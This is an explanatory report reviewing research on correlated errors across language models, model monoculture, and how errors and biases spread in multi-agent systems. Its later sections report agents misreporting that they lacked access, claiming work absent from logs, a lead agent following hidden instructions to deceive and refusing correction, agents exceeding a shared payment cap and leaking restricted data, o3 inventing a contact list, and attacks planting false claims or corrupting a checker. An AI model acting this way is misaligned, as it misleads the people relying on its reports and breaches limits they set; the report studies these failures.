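Part of the correlation came from preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that people prefer or a scoring system rates highly. In a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, this stage raised the correlation between copies from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%.

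The formula for the effective number applies to averages, so its result cannot replace the three flags in the fraud example. The fraud calculation needs separate figures for how often the agencies agree about honest claimants and about fraudulent ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, covering more than 350 models. It compares 71 models in pairs on one set of multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would have produced agreement a third of the time. On a harder set of questions, pairs from 349 models agreed 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% by chance.

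The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r concerns how often they are wrong together. Suppose two models each get 20% of questions wrong, independently. They will both be wrong on 4% of questions and r will be zero, but they could still choose the same wrong answer on 60% of that 4%. A yes-or-no flag can be wrong in only one way, so agreement in Kim's sense would always be 100%.

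Models from the same developer, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more often when they were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim's team knew of no public link between them. Agencies that buy from different suppliers can therefore still make the same errors.

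Similar errors also make one model a poor check on another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, wrong answers that matched its own counted as correct. This made less accurate models look better than they were, especially those from the same developer as the marking model.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, dispute how much of this agreement reflects similarity between models. Two unrelated models may both fail on a question because it is hard. When they allowed for each question's difficulty, the excess agreement in the same two datasets shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models became slightly negative.

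But a question's difficulty is hard to measure when all the models are alike. If every model in a comparison has the same weakness, the questions it affects will look hard, and the results won't reveal the weakness. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but correlated when other companies' models were included. They conclude that they cannot tell from these results which explanation is right.

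Either explanation gives the police analyst less reason to trust the agreement. If lump-sum payments are hard for every model to interpret, three flags on someone with back pay are not independent evidence, even if the models have nothing else in common. The cause matters more when an agency looks for a remedy, because switching to a different model may fix a shared weakness but won't make an ambiguous payslip clearer.

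### When many organisations use the same model

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analysed this kind of monoculture in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice for each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall than independent, less consistent evaluators would. Each organisation considers its own accuracy and has little reason to consider how its independence benefits others.

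People assessed by several agencies risk being rejected by all of them for the same reason. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked in 2022 whether shared components lead to such repeated rejection, and Connor Toups and colleagues reported in 2023 that deployed systems produce similar outcomes for the same people.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring by having language models rank 60 CVs for the same job. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of its list. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would have received no interview. With 20 different language models, about 20% received none. If every firm used the same model, the figure would be 75%, because all the firms would interview the same people. Some exclusion is reasonable, since some applicants do not suit the job.

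When each firm could hire only one person, however, monoculture helped the applicants who found work, on average, because the favoured ones had several offers and could choose the job they liked best. This matches a theoretical prediction by Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg. The result is less reassuring for benefits claimants, because wrongly refusing one person does not pass the benefit to someone else who needs it.

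Employers did worst in the simulation when they all used the same randomly chosen model. They did best when each used the latest model from a different company. The latest models made more similar mistakes than a random selection did, but in this case their greater accuracy more than made up for it.

A better shared system can therefore reduce the total number of errors while concentrating them on fewer people. Suppose three agencies assess the same 1,000 honest claimants. They can keep separate systems that each wrongly flag 10% of the claimants, independently of one another, or adopt a shared system that wrongly flags 5%.

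| Result among 1,000 honest claimants | Three separate systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| False flags in total | 300 | 150 |
| People with at least one false flag | 271 | 50 |
| People with false flags at two or more agencies | 28 | 50 |
| People with false flags at all three agencies | 1 | 50 |

The shared system is better if each flag does separate harm, or if one flag is enough to start a damaging investigation. The separate systems are better if the agencies decide by majority, or if a person needs approval from only one of them. The shared system would have to wrongly flag no more than 2.8% of honest claimants to match the separate systems under majority voting, and no more than 0.1% to leave as few people with three false flags.

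Separate systems have these advantages only if they make different mistakes. If all three wrongly flagged the same 100 people, the shared system would be better on every row of the table. Before paying for separate systems, the agencies would need to test whether the systems wrongly flag different people.

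## Laboratory tests of error and bias in groups of agents

Researchers have tested groups of agents in which one operator controls every agent and can read every message. The agents are usually simpler than those an agency would use. Most are language models that exchange text but have no tools for opening a payslip or querying a register.

### Factual errors that fade along a chain

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) asked chains of two or three language models to write about ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and everything the earlier models had written, then wrote an updated answer. The researchers ran 250 chains of each length with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B.

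Software split each answer into single factual claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The score combined the claims' similarity to a set of reference facts with another language model's judgement. The average score fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

By this measure, errors decreased. But factual accuracy, a separate measure of agreement with the reference facts, also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769 across three agents. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have reported that errors were slightly amplified.

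Changes to individual claims explain part of the difference. Of the claims that the researchers tracked from one agent to the next, 35% were wrong and then corrected, and another 19% moved closer to the facts. About 21% stayed wrong and 7% got worse. The agents deleted 11%, and almost 4% were correct claims that the agents distorted or needlessly removed. Deleting a false claim lowers the hallucination score, but so does deleting a doubtful claim that is true. In the payslip case, the housing agent would help by deleting the "high risk" marker, but not by deleting a note that the payment might be holiday pay.

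The order of the models matters too. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama-3-70B third, so part of the fall could reflect differences between the models rather than correction. When Jamshidi and colleagues compared all six possible orders, the last model made the biggest difference.

| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination score in the two orders | Factual accuracy in the two orders |
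|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

Some of the attenuation does seem real. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and had nothing to read, but 0.33 or 0.34 when it went last. A single model that revised its own answer scored 0.371, so part of the improvement does not require a second model.

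Chains that ended with Llama-3-70B had the lowest hallucination scores and the lowest accuracy. Surprisingly, this 2024 model did better than GPT-5.3 at avoiding false claims, perhaps because it wrote plainer answers, with fewer details that the reference facts did not cover.

### Factual errors that grow

Saeid Jamshidi, who led that work, found growth in a second experiment, described in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*. Groups of six agents built on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 general-knowledge questions, most of them from a collection designed to draw out popular misconceptions. In each of five rounds, the agents read their neighbours' previous answers.

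Jamshidi divided the share of false claims in the last round by the share in the first, so a result above 1 means errors grew. The abstract reports 1.34, which appears to contradict the finding that errors shrank in the chains.

However, the 1.34 comes from groups under attack. Without an attack, the factor was 0.94 in one of the paper's tables and 1.00 in another, so errors shrank slightly or stayed level. Errors grew by a factor of 1.28 when one agent planted false claims, and by 1.12 when two agents planted matching ones. The factor was highest, at 1.45, when a corrupted checker accepted false claims as verified.

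The factor was above 1 even when only 5% of all claims were planted. It was 1.03 at that level, 1.24 at 10% and 1.96 at 30%.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the tables are inconsistent. With a corrupted checker, for example, the share of false claims rose from 8.9% in the first round to 16.4% in the fifth, which is a factor of 1.84 rather than the reported 1.45. In all the tables, errors grew under attack but not without one.

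An attacker's false claim differs from an honest mistake, but an agent can receive either from a source it has no reason to doubt. The corrupted checker most closely resembles the payslip case. If the housing agent treats the benefits register as verified, a wrong entry in the register is more dangerous than a wrong remark from another agent.

More contact between agents made the problem worse. The factor under attack was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent read every other agent, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents acted as hubs. It reached 1.68 when Jamshidi extended the discussion from five rounds to ten, and 1.61 with twelve agents instead of six.

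Mixing models did little to limit the growth of errors. Errors grew by a factor of 1.49 in groups made up entirely of GPT-5.3 agents, 1.28 in all-Qwen groups and 1.20 in all-DeepSeek groups. The mixed group's factor was 1.34, close to the average of the three and worse than using DeepSeek alone.

Jamshidi also tested a defence that gives less weight to unreliable agents, checks claims against outside evidence and disconnects the least reliable ones. It reduced the share of false claims from 11.8% to 7.2%. The outside checks helped most, reducing the share to 8.9% on their own. But the full defence depended on accurate verdicts. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30% of them, the share of false claims was 11.9%, about the same as with no defence. At 40%, it was 14.2%, which is worse than with no defence.

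### Preferences that strengthen along a chain

Bias is harder to score than factual error, because one decision rarely shows whether a system favours a group. In *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, Li, Gao and Wang (2026) adapted 70 scenarios from Discrim-Eval, a discrimination test created by the AI company Anthropic, about decisions such as a work visa, a job offer or a kidney transplant. The original test requires a yes or no about one person. In the adapted version, agents chose among three candidates who were in almost identical circumstances but differed in age, gender and race. Each agent divided a probability of 1 among the three and explained its choice, and the next agents in the chain could read the explanation.

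The researchers treated an even split as unbiased and measured the distance from it with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. With three candidates, the calculation in their worked examples comes down to

G = ⅔ × (highest probability − lowest probability)

A split of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 gives a coefficient of 0.267. If the next agent answers 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the coefficient rises to 0.400. It ranges from zero for an even split to 0.667 for complete certainty. The general formula in the same paper has a different divisor, which would give complete certainty a coefficient of 1, but this does not affect comparisons between one agent and the next.

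Li and colleagues built chains of four identical agents from each of eight models. For seven of the models, the last agent was less even-handed than the first, as shown by a higher coefficient. GPT-4o-mini had the largest relative increase, from 0.099 to 0.163. On the scale of the worked examples, its average gap between the most and least favoured candidates widened from about 15 percentage points to 24. The coefficients for the other six models rose by between 22% and 52%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's coefficient fell from 0.149 to 0.119, although the researchers describe the amplification as consistent.

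Giving the agents different jobs did not solve the problem. In one arrangement, a judge made the first assessment, an analyst examined it, a "reflector" reviewed the quality of the earlier reasoning, and a summariser combined everything. The reflector's split was more even than the analyst's with six of the eight models, but the summariser's was less even than the reflector's with all eight. A check in the middle of a chain may achieve little if the last agent can still read the opinions that came before the check and is asked to include them.

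These results show that preferences strengthened, but they don't always show that the preferences were unfair. In a printed transcript of the kidney scenario, agents gave a 50-year-old patient a probability of 0.8 at the start of the chain and 0.9 at the end, ahead of patients aged 80 and 90. They cited life expectancy, which a hospital might consider a legitimate reason. The instructions also told agents to consider age, race and gender, and to say who should be "prioritised". In a scenario about suspending a website account, it is unclear whether "prioritised" means protected or suspended.

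The coefficient can also fall when an agent answers the wrong question. In another transcript, three agents considered which of three people to meet for a date and increasingly favoured the youngest. The fourth agent wrote about insurance claims for water damage instead, found the three claimants equally deserving, and split its probability almost evenly, so the measured bias fell nearly to zero.

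### Group identity and competition

Questions with a clear right answer avoid some of these problems. *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (Nguyen, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used questions that could prompt a stereotyped answer but do not provide enough information to justify one, such as who got drunk after an office outing. The right answer is always "unknown". Four agents answered separately, then read each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own answers over several rounds.

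The researchers told some agents to represent a social group. In the harshest condition, these were the two groups the question was about. The researchers also instructed the agents to cooperate, debate or compete. Competing agents had to argue for their own group's answer and look for flaws in the others' arguments. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini agents ended without a stereotyped answer on one of the three sets of questions.

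| Arrangement | Agents without group identities | Agents representing rival groups |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 93.1% | 86.4% |
| Four agents cooperating | 93.1% | 84.3% |
| Four agents debating | 92.8% | 77.6% |
| Four agents competing | 86.5% | 26.7% |

Without group identities, cooperation and debate made almost no difference. The collapse to 26.7% required both rival identities and an instruction to compete.

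Smaller models were more easily affected. Llama-3.1-8B avoided stereotypes in 66.0% of cases when it worked alone. Four copies without group identities avoided them in 64.1% of cases when they debated, 59.6% when they cooperated and 53.2% when they competed.

The comparison with a single agent is stricter on groups, because Nguyen and colleagues count a conversation as free of stereotypes only if every agent's final answer is, which gives four agents four chances to fail. If each independently avoided stereotypes 93.1% of the time, all four would do so in only 75% of conversations. The cooperating GPT-4.1-mini agents did so in 93.1%, so their discussion may have helped, although copies of the same model also tend to fail on the same questions. The extra chances to fail cannot alone explain the worst result. Four independent agents with rival identities, each succeeding 86.4% of the time,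 would all succeed in about 56% of conversations, twice the competing agents' share.

The researchers also measured amplification as the number of agents giving stereotyped answers in a later round, divided by the number at the start. The highest ratio they reported was more than three, for competing Qwen-2.5-7B agents. With one of OpenAI's small models, the ratio was above two for agents that cooperated or debated, and lower for those that competed. But the cooperating and debating groups gave fewer stereotyped answers overall than the competing ones, and they started with so few that a small increase could double the number.

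### Why agents come to agree

Conformity means changing an answer to match the answers of others, without better evidence. Li and colleagues' published transcripts contain clear signs of it. In the dating scenario, the second agent played an engineer and the third a lawyer, and the lawyer repeated the engineer's probabilities and reasons word for word. In the kidney scenario, the analyst repeated the judge's full explanation before adding a sentence of its own.

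Li and colleagues compared chains in which each agent read every previous answer with chains in which each agent read only the one before. Preferences strengthened in both, but more when agents saw the full history. This may be because agents counted the same opinion more than once, since several earlier answers can all repeat the first.

A single sentence can start a group of agents amplifying a bias. In a visa scenario, a Gemini model gave applicants aged 40, 60 and 90 probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. When the researchers added a statement that young people often innovate, the first agent changed its answer to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second moved to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The third and fourth kept the second agent's figures.

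Li and colleagues call the added sentence neutral, but it is hardly neutral in a choice between people of different ages. They describe the result as a rapid echo chamber, although the first agent made most of the shift before it had any other agent to agree with, and the later agents mainly preserved it. The result comes from only one scenario, but it shows how a general remark in a shared file could affect every later decision about a person without being false or mentioning that person.

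Agents can also agree because they started with the same tendency. Nguyen and colleagues found that new stereotypes appeared and spread mostly in the first round of discussion. They suggest that agents often already shared a stereotype, so they needed little persuasion to settle on it. When agents for different social groups held conflicting stereotypes, they defended their own views more aggressively.

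Hiding earlier answers prevents conformity, but it does not help if every agent would have reached the same wrong conclusion alone. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by comparing a group with agents that revise their answers without reading anyone else's. *Hallucination Cascade* included such a comparison, in which a single model revising its own work accounted for about a third of the improvement.

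### One biased agent or several

*Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several biased agents distort a decision more than one does. The agents predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, and some received a hidden instruction to favour either female or male students in borderline cases.

The researchers measured the effect by comparing each system with and without the hidden instruction. Their score was the drop in the favoured group's predicted failure rate plus the rise in the other group's. If the instruction lowers the rate for women from 40% to 30% and raises the rate for men from 40% to 45%, the score is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A score of zero means the instruction had no net effect.

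The simplest system was a single agent that made the prediction. The largest had three agents and a conventional statistical model, which received no biased instruction. One agent described patterns in the data and another made a prediction. If the agent and the statistical model agreed, the system used the statistical result; otherwise, a third agent acted as judge.

The table shows the scores for the mathematics course when the instruction favoured women. The last column gives the sum of the scores from three separate tests, each with only one biased agent in the large system.

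| Model | One biased agent working alone | Large system with all three agents biased | Sum of three tests with one biased agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.088 | 0.103 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.171 | 0.090 | 0.184 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.387 | 0.366 | 0.188 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.290 | 0.083 | 0.128 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 0.296 | 0.143 | 0.194 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that biased agents together produce more bias than the sum of their separate effects. In these figures, that is true of Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 but not of the other three models. The conclusion also depends on what the system is compared with. Three biased agents produced a higher score than any one of them in the same system, but for every model except GPT-5.4, the large system had a lower score than one biased agent working alone.

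The statistical model probably accounts for much of this. When only the predicting agent was biased, the average score across the five models was 0.054 in the large system, compared with 0.205 in a smaller system without the statistical model or the judge. This protection is weaker when the judge is also biased, because the judge decides cases where the prediction and the statistical model disagree. With Gemini 3, the score rose from 0.077 when only the predicting agent was biased to 0.366 when all three agents were.

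The bias also had more effect when it matched a pattern already in the data. In the mathematics course, where women passed more often, the average score for a single agent was 0.246 when the instruction favoured women and 0.095 when it favoured men. In a Portuguese language course, where men passed more often, the instruction to favour men had the larger effect. A small bias in an agent could therefore do more damage in an agency whose records already show a matching pattern.

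### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from where each group started relative to the level at which its corrections and new errors balance. The chains in *Hallucination Cascade* started with a score of 0.42, which left a lot to correct. The undisturbed groups in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* started with less than 2% false claims and stayed at about that level. In the scenarios with three candidates, most models started close to an even split, so a preference had more room to grow than to shrink.

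A model's starting coefficient does not fully explain how the coefficient changed. Qwen-Max and Gemini 1.5 Pro began the four-agent chains with similar coefficients, 0.140 and 0.149, but Qwen-Max's rose by half and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by a fifth. DeepSeek-R1's starting coefficient was the highest of the eight models, and it still rose by 42%.

The task matters because a later agent can correct a mistake only if it has the right information or can find it. A second language model has a good chance of noticing a wrong claim about photosynthesis, which every biology textbook covers, but no model has learned from its training that a warehouse worker's March payment was overdue holiday pay. The attenuation that Jamshidi and colleagues found is therefore a poor guide to errors about private individuals. Their agents also had the original question, which an agent that receives only a label does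 not have.

Instructions can matter more than the number of agents. With rival identities, replacing one GPT-4.1-mini agent with four cooperating ones lowered the share of stereotype-free conversations by about two percentage points. Telling the four to compete lowered it by another 58 points. The agents in *Hallucination Cascade* were asked to improve an answer, whereas Li and colleagues told theirs to pick a favourite and to weigh age, race and gender. Unsurprisingly, the first task reduced errors and the second strengthened preferences.

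The effect of layout is more consistent. In a separate test by Nguyen and colleagues, five cooperating Llama-3.1-70B agents with rival identities avoided stereotypes in 83.9% of conversations when they formed a chain, and in 70.7% when each agent read all the others. With GPT-4o-mini agents, the figures were 86.9% and 81.8%. Planted errors also spread less in rings than in fully connected groups. These tests involved planted falsehoods or rival identities, so they do not show that cutting links would help a group whose members are mostly right.

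Researchers also mean different things by amplification. The two experiments on factual errors measure how much of the agents' text is wrong. The Gini coefficient measures how strongly an agent prefers one candidate, which is closer to confidence. Nguyen and colleagues count the agents that give a stereotyped answer, which measures spread. None of these metrics includes harm to a person.

Even with one measure, the choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, errors grew during discussion in the six-agent group with a growth factor of 1.34, but the group still ended with a slightly lower share of false claims than a single agent (11.8% versus 13.1%). An agency deciding whether to use several agents needs to compare the group with a single agent, while an engineer trying to improve the discussion needs to compare the group's errors before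 and after it.

Newer models have since replaced most of those tested in these experiments. The main results on stereotypes and on choices between candidates come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Hallucination Cascade* combines GPT-5.3 with two models from 2024. The student predictions came from more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, but these have successors too.

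Stronger models were usually harder to mislead. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, avoided stereotypes more often than the 8B version in every setting that Nguyen and colleagues compared. But recent models can still differ widely. Given the same hidden instruction to favour women, a single Gemini 3 agent shifted its predictions more than four times as much as a single GPT-5.4 agent. Replacing one recent model with another may therefore change the result more than rearranging the agents.

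## Tests and observations of agents that serve different organisations

Agents that work for different organisations have documents that the other agents cannot open, and those organisations may want different things. In October 2026 Shekkizhar and colleagues, led by researchers at the software company Salesforce, published a large study of agents under these conditions.

### Agents with private documents

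Each agent ran in its own container, a sealed software environment with its own documents, passwords and tools. It could find other agents in a directory and exchange messages with them, but could not open their files. A lead agent submitted the final result. The agents ran in three commercial coding tools (Claude Code, Codex and Cursor) on models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6.

The researchers recorded more than 2,500 runs of 488 scenarios, which they grouped into eight families.

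| Family | Interests of the principals | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Legal work | Shared | 224 |
| Data requests in a growing team | Shared | 83 |
| Customer records | Shared | 48 |
| Risk management | Shared | 19 |
| Software engineering | Partly shared | 46 |
| Security incidents | Partly shared | 10 |
| Commerce | Opposed | 32 |
| Contract negotiation | Opposed | 26 |

In about three quarters of the scenarios, the agents shared a goal, and many of them represented colleagues or departments. In the customer-records family, for example, a coordinator needed information from the pricing, legal and marketing agents. A benefits agency and a police force have much less in common than such colleagues or departments do.

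The researchers scored each run at three levels. They checked what the environment had recorded, such as the commands an agent ran, and whether the filed result was correct. They also checked each agent's messages for leaks, invented claims and disloyalty to its principal. An agent can file a correct result and still claim to have done work that does not appear in the logs.

They derived 20 types of failure from these runs. Five concern finding other agents and delegating work to them, five concern mistaken or inconsistent records, four concern checking claims, and six concern conduct.

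### Claims that nobody checked

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case in which an agent fetched a document or queried a source again to test another agent's factual claim. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, and they noticed when a claim contradicted records they already had. If the housing agent behaved this way, it could correct the benefits agency's marker only when information it already had contradicted the marker.

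Agents did check each other's work when the procedure required it. In one software scenario, a release agent had to test another agent's file before approving it. The file failed the first round, and the release agent approved the release only after later versions had passed.

The absence of voluntary checks is striking, but it is hard to express as a rate because the researchers do not report how many runs contained a false claim that the receiver could have tested. Some agents could not check claims directly, because the documents were in someone else's container or the agents had no internet access. They could still have questioned the sender again or asked another agent.

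One of the published traces comes from an antitrust case. A lead agent running in Codex had to compare estimates of market shares, but its folder held only some of the documents. The directory listed three specialists, and the lead contacted none of them. Its memorandum listed an expert's report and a sales spreadsheet as "not reviewed because not provided", although the technical specialist had the report and the financial analyst had the spreadsheet.

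The memorandum still scored 0.75 out of 1. A lead running in Cursor with the same assignment did ask for help but filed before the technical specialist could deliver an assessment, and it scored 0.95. The score mainly reflected the finished document, so one can infer little from it about what the other agents knew.

Wrongly marking information as "not provided" can do more damage than leaving the entry blank, because it suggests that someone looked for the information. For example, if a benefits agent wrote "no explanation supplied" next to a payment in a claimant's file, a housing agent might conclude that she had failed to explain it, even if her employer's letter explaining the payment was in another department's folder.

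Whether a lead asked for help depended mostly on the wording of its assignment. Leads tended to contact another agent when the assignment said which documents that agent held, and often ignored the directory otherwise. In 46 runs, Codex leads sent no messages and did not mention the other agents.

In the other trace, an agent falsely reported that it had no access. The team had to find the result of the 2026 World Cup final, which took place after the models' training data ended. The agent, running in Cursor, was the only one of the lead's colleagues that could reach the internet. When its built-in browsing tool refused two requests, it told the lead that it could not verify the result. It never tried a command-line request, and the team scored zero. In another run, a Codex agent in the same position used the command line and found that Spain had beaten Argentina 1–0 after extra time.

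Such a report could stop a whole team from trying again. In one run, an agent concluded that "nobody in this group has working internet/news access right now", although one member did. In another run, two agents compared notes and correctly concluded that they were offline. One of them wrote "two independent agents, two independent checks, same conclusion". A reader could not have told from the messages alone which team was wrong.

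All the scenarios were constructed, and none concerned welfare or policing. Shekkizhar and colleagues say that their results show which failures occur, not how often. They also tested each model mainly in its own developer's tool, so they cannot fully separate the model's effects from the tool's. Analysis agents did much of the tagging. People verified the most important tags, but the process may still have missed some events, possibly including a voluntary check.

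### An objection that stayed in the notes

Noticing a contradiction did not always keep the error out of the final record. In a security scenario, a lead agent had private instructions to hide which computer an attacker had used, and it isolated the wrong one. An analyst's agent compared the lead's claim with its own records, identified the right computer and objected, but the lead refused to change its decision. In the analyst's final record, the written account named the right computer, but the field for the isolated computer still contained the wrong one.

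The lead was following an instruction to deceive, but an honest mistake could survive in the same way, because an agent that reads only the field will never see the objection.

The researchers treat the entry as a failure. It is wrong if the field means "the computer that needed isolating", but it could be literally true if the field means "the computer that the lead isolated".

### One word with two meanings

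Reid and colleagues call this kind of ambiguity semantic divergence. For example, a purchasing agent might mark an order "authorised" to mean that a manager has approved negotiations up to a certain price. The supplier's agent might take the word to mean a final commitment and ship the goods. Each agent would have acted correctly by its own organisation's definition, and the organisations may not notice the disagreement until the goods arrive.

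An agent's authority can also change between the time it checks and the time it acts. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend 20,000 dollars on server hardware. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been 10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

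These examples illustrate the mechanism but do not show how often it occurs. The closest measurement is in *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated agents within a single company. *EAIR* tested ten models in each of five workflows. In one workflow, a finance manager says in a meeting that they personally lean towards supporting an 18% discount, but the pricing committee has not approved it. Agents then summarise the meeting, update the customer database, prepare a forecast and email the customer. In 38 of 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval.

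This error most often started in the status field of the customer database. In the first round, 43 of 150 database entries misstated the status of the decision, compared with 3 of 146 written summaries. This complicates the usual advice to replace free text with structured fields, because a field with a fixed set of values may have none for "one manager is in favour". However, 137 of the 146 summaries misrepresented how firmly the information was established.

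Later steps caught 60 of the 96 handoff errors before they reached the customer. However, the agents all worked within one company's procedures. Two organisations that use different definitions would be less likely to notice such errors.

### Permitted actions that break a shared limit

Agents can also cause harm without passing on any false information. In another workflow, Ma and colleagues had five service agents deal with the same customer one after another. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit, but the company capped the total at 40 dollars a quarter. Three payments of 15 dollars, for example, could each be within the agent's limit but would together exceed the cap.

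The total exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and every model failed at least once. The agents could look up earlier payments, but they did so less often and paid out more when the researchers increased the pressure to perform.

The harm here grows because each agent considers only its own decision, not because an error spreads between agents or anyone becomes more confident in a wrong answer. Separate organisations may not even have a shared payment history to consult. If three agencies each recover a debt from the warehouse worker's wages, each deduction could be lawful, but together they could leave her unable to pay the rent.

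In another workflow, a specialist agent received requests through an intermediary and could always ask what the original requester was allowed to see. It did not ask in any of the 90 runs, and restricted information reached an unauthorised person in 70 of them. This partly answers the doubt about whether agents had a chance to check, although the agent could check permission here rather than the truth of a claim.

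The sender's power also affected whether agents accepted a false claim. When an intern wrongly blamed a supplier for a technical failure, 1.7% of the public findings repeated the accusation. When the same claim came from a vice-president with power over the reviewing agent, 20% did, and the reviewer looked at less of the evidence. A follow-up suggested that the power mattered more than the title, but its 48 runs were too few to settle the question. If agents respond to other organisations in the same way, a small housing office's agent may be slow to challenge a marker from the agency that funds it.

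Ma and colleagues list 13 risks. One is false corroboration from a shared origin, the mistake the police agent makes when it counts a copied marker as a second opinion. They did not test this risk, but when they ran their auditing agent on 100 logs from other researchers' multi-agent systems, it repeatedly found later agents treating an earlier agent's uncertain claim as established fact.

Like the Salesforce scenarios, these workflows were designed to expose failures, so a figure such as 47 out of 60 does not estimate how often real companies exceed their limits.

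### How often organisations connect their agents

These failures matter between organisations only if their agents are connected, and so far few seem to be. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups. Companies mostly used agents internally, for work that a person could review or software could test. They rarely designed agents to coordinate with one another, apart from coding agents that create temporary helpers. Agents serving different employees could still interact accidentally through a shared document or calendar.

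Companies placed tight limits on agents that dealt with the public. These agents typically extracted data from submitted documents or answered questions according to a handbook. One agent might pass a customer to another, but it usually handed over the entire original request, whereas the housing agency in the payslip case receives only a label. Often only one agent was active at a time. The misunderstandings that the experiments produced are therefore unlikely in these companies' systems.

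The consultations were not a survey. The acknowledgements name ten people, and the results describe a market that was changing quickly.

Reid and colleagues also give examples of emerging links between firms, most of which still have an agent on only one side.

- Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, but people negotiate for the suppliers.
- HappyRobot's agents agree freight rates for companies such as DHL, mostly with human carriers.
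- In a 2025 trial run by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns without sharing customer data. This is a precedent for cooperation, although it did not involve agents talking to each other.
- Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to buy things. The shop and the banks can tell that an agent made the purchase.

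Agents can also become linked without an agreement between their organisations. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, agents read posts by other owners' agents.

More recent evidence also suggests that direct links are uncommon. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol is an open standard that lets agents from different suppliers find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. In *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. This is an imperfect measure, because firms can connect agents without A2A and can use it internally. The cloud data company Eon, for example, used it for three parts of its own assistant. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*, Eon's team reports that the protocol did not carry enough information about where an answer came from for a second person to check it.

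When Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the A2A protocol with a direct relay, the results showed no consistent change. The content of the messages mattered more than how they were sent. A common protocol may therefore make agents easier to link without making the information they exchange more reliable.

### The contact list that never existed

The best-documented case of agents reinforcing an error outside a controlled test is the search for 93 invented contacts in the AI Village. The agents had a single operator, so the case shows how such an error can persist but not how it crosses an organisational boundary. The original source is the *Season 2 Recap* by AI Digest, which runs the experiment. Each agent had a computer and memory files, and Kozobarich adds in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that they could communicate by group chat, email and Google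 Docs.

The agents were organising a public event for 100 people when o3 invented the list. o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look the list up, but Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the file and made an empty one.

The search produced new records. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 later added some media outlets. A newcomer to the project would have found files with real addresses, which would have made the original list seem more plausible.

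AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline of the same project, reports that o3 even supplied digital fingerprints for files that were not there. A language model wrote the timeline's summary, which carries a warning about possible errors. The summary dates the imaginary list to about a week before the agents chose a park for the event, whereas the recap places its invention after that choice. But the timeline quotes a message from the operator about a similar belief, that responses to the sign-up form had been lost. The operator told the agents that one of them had probably made this up and that they had all then saved it to memory.

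AI Digest attributes this to o3 inventing facts more often than the other agents, and to the others tending to accept what they heard and write it into their memories. But Gemini 2.5 Pro apparently forgot about artwork it had made for the event after it emailed some to the other agents and they ignored it. The operator could not explain why the false list outlasted the real artwork.

The false belief lasted for days even though the operator could read everything. If the file had belonged to another organisation, an outsider might not have known that it was empty.

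### Why incident databases miss these failures

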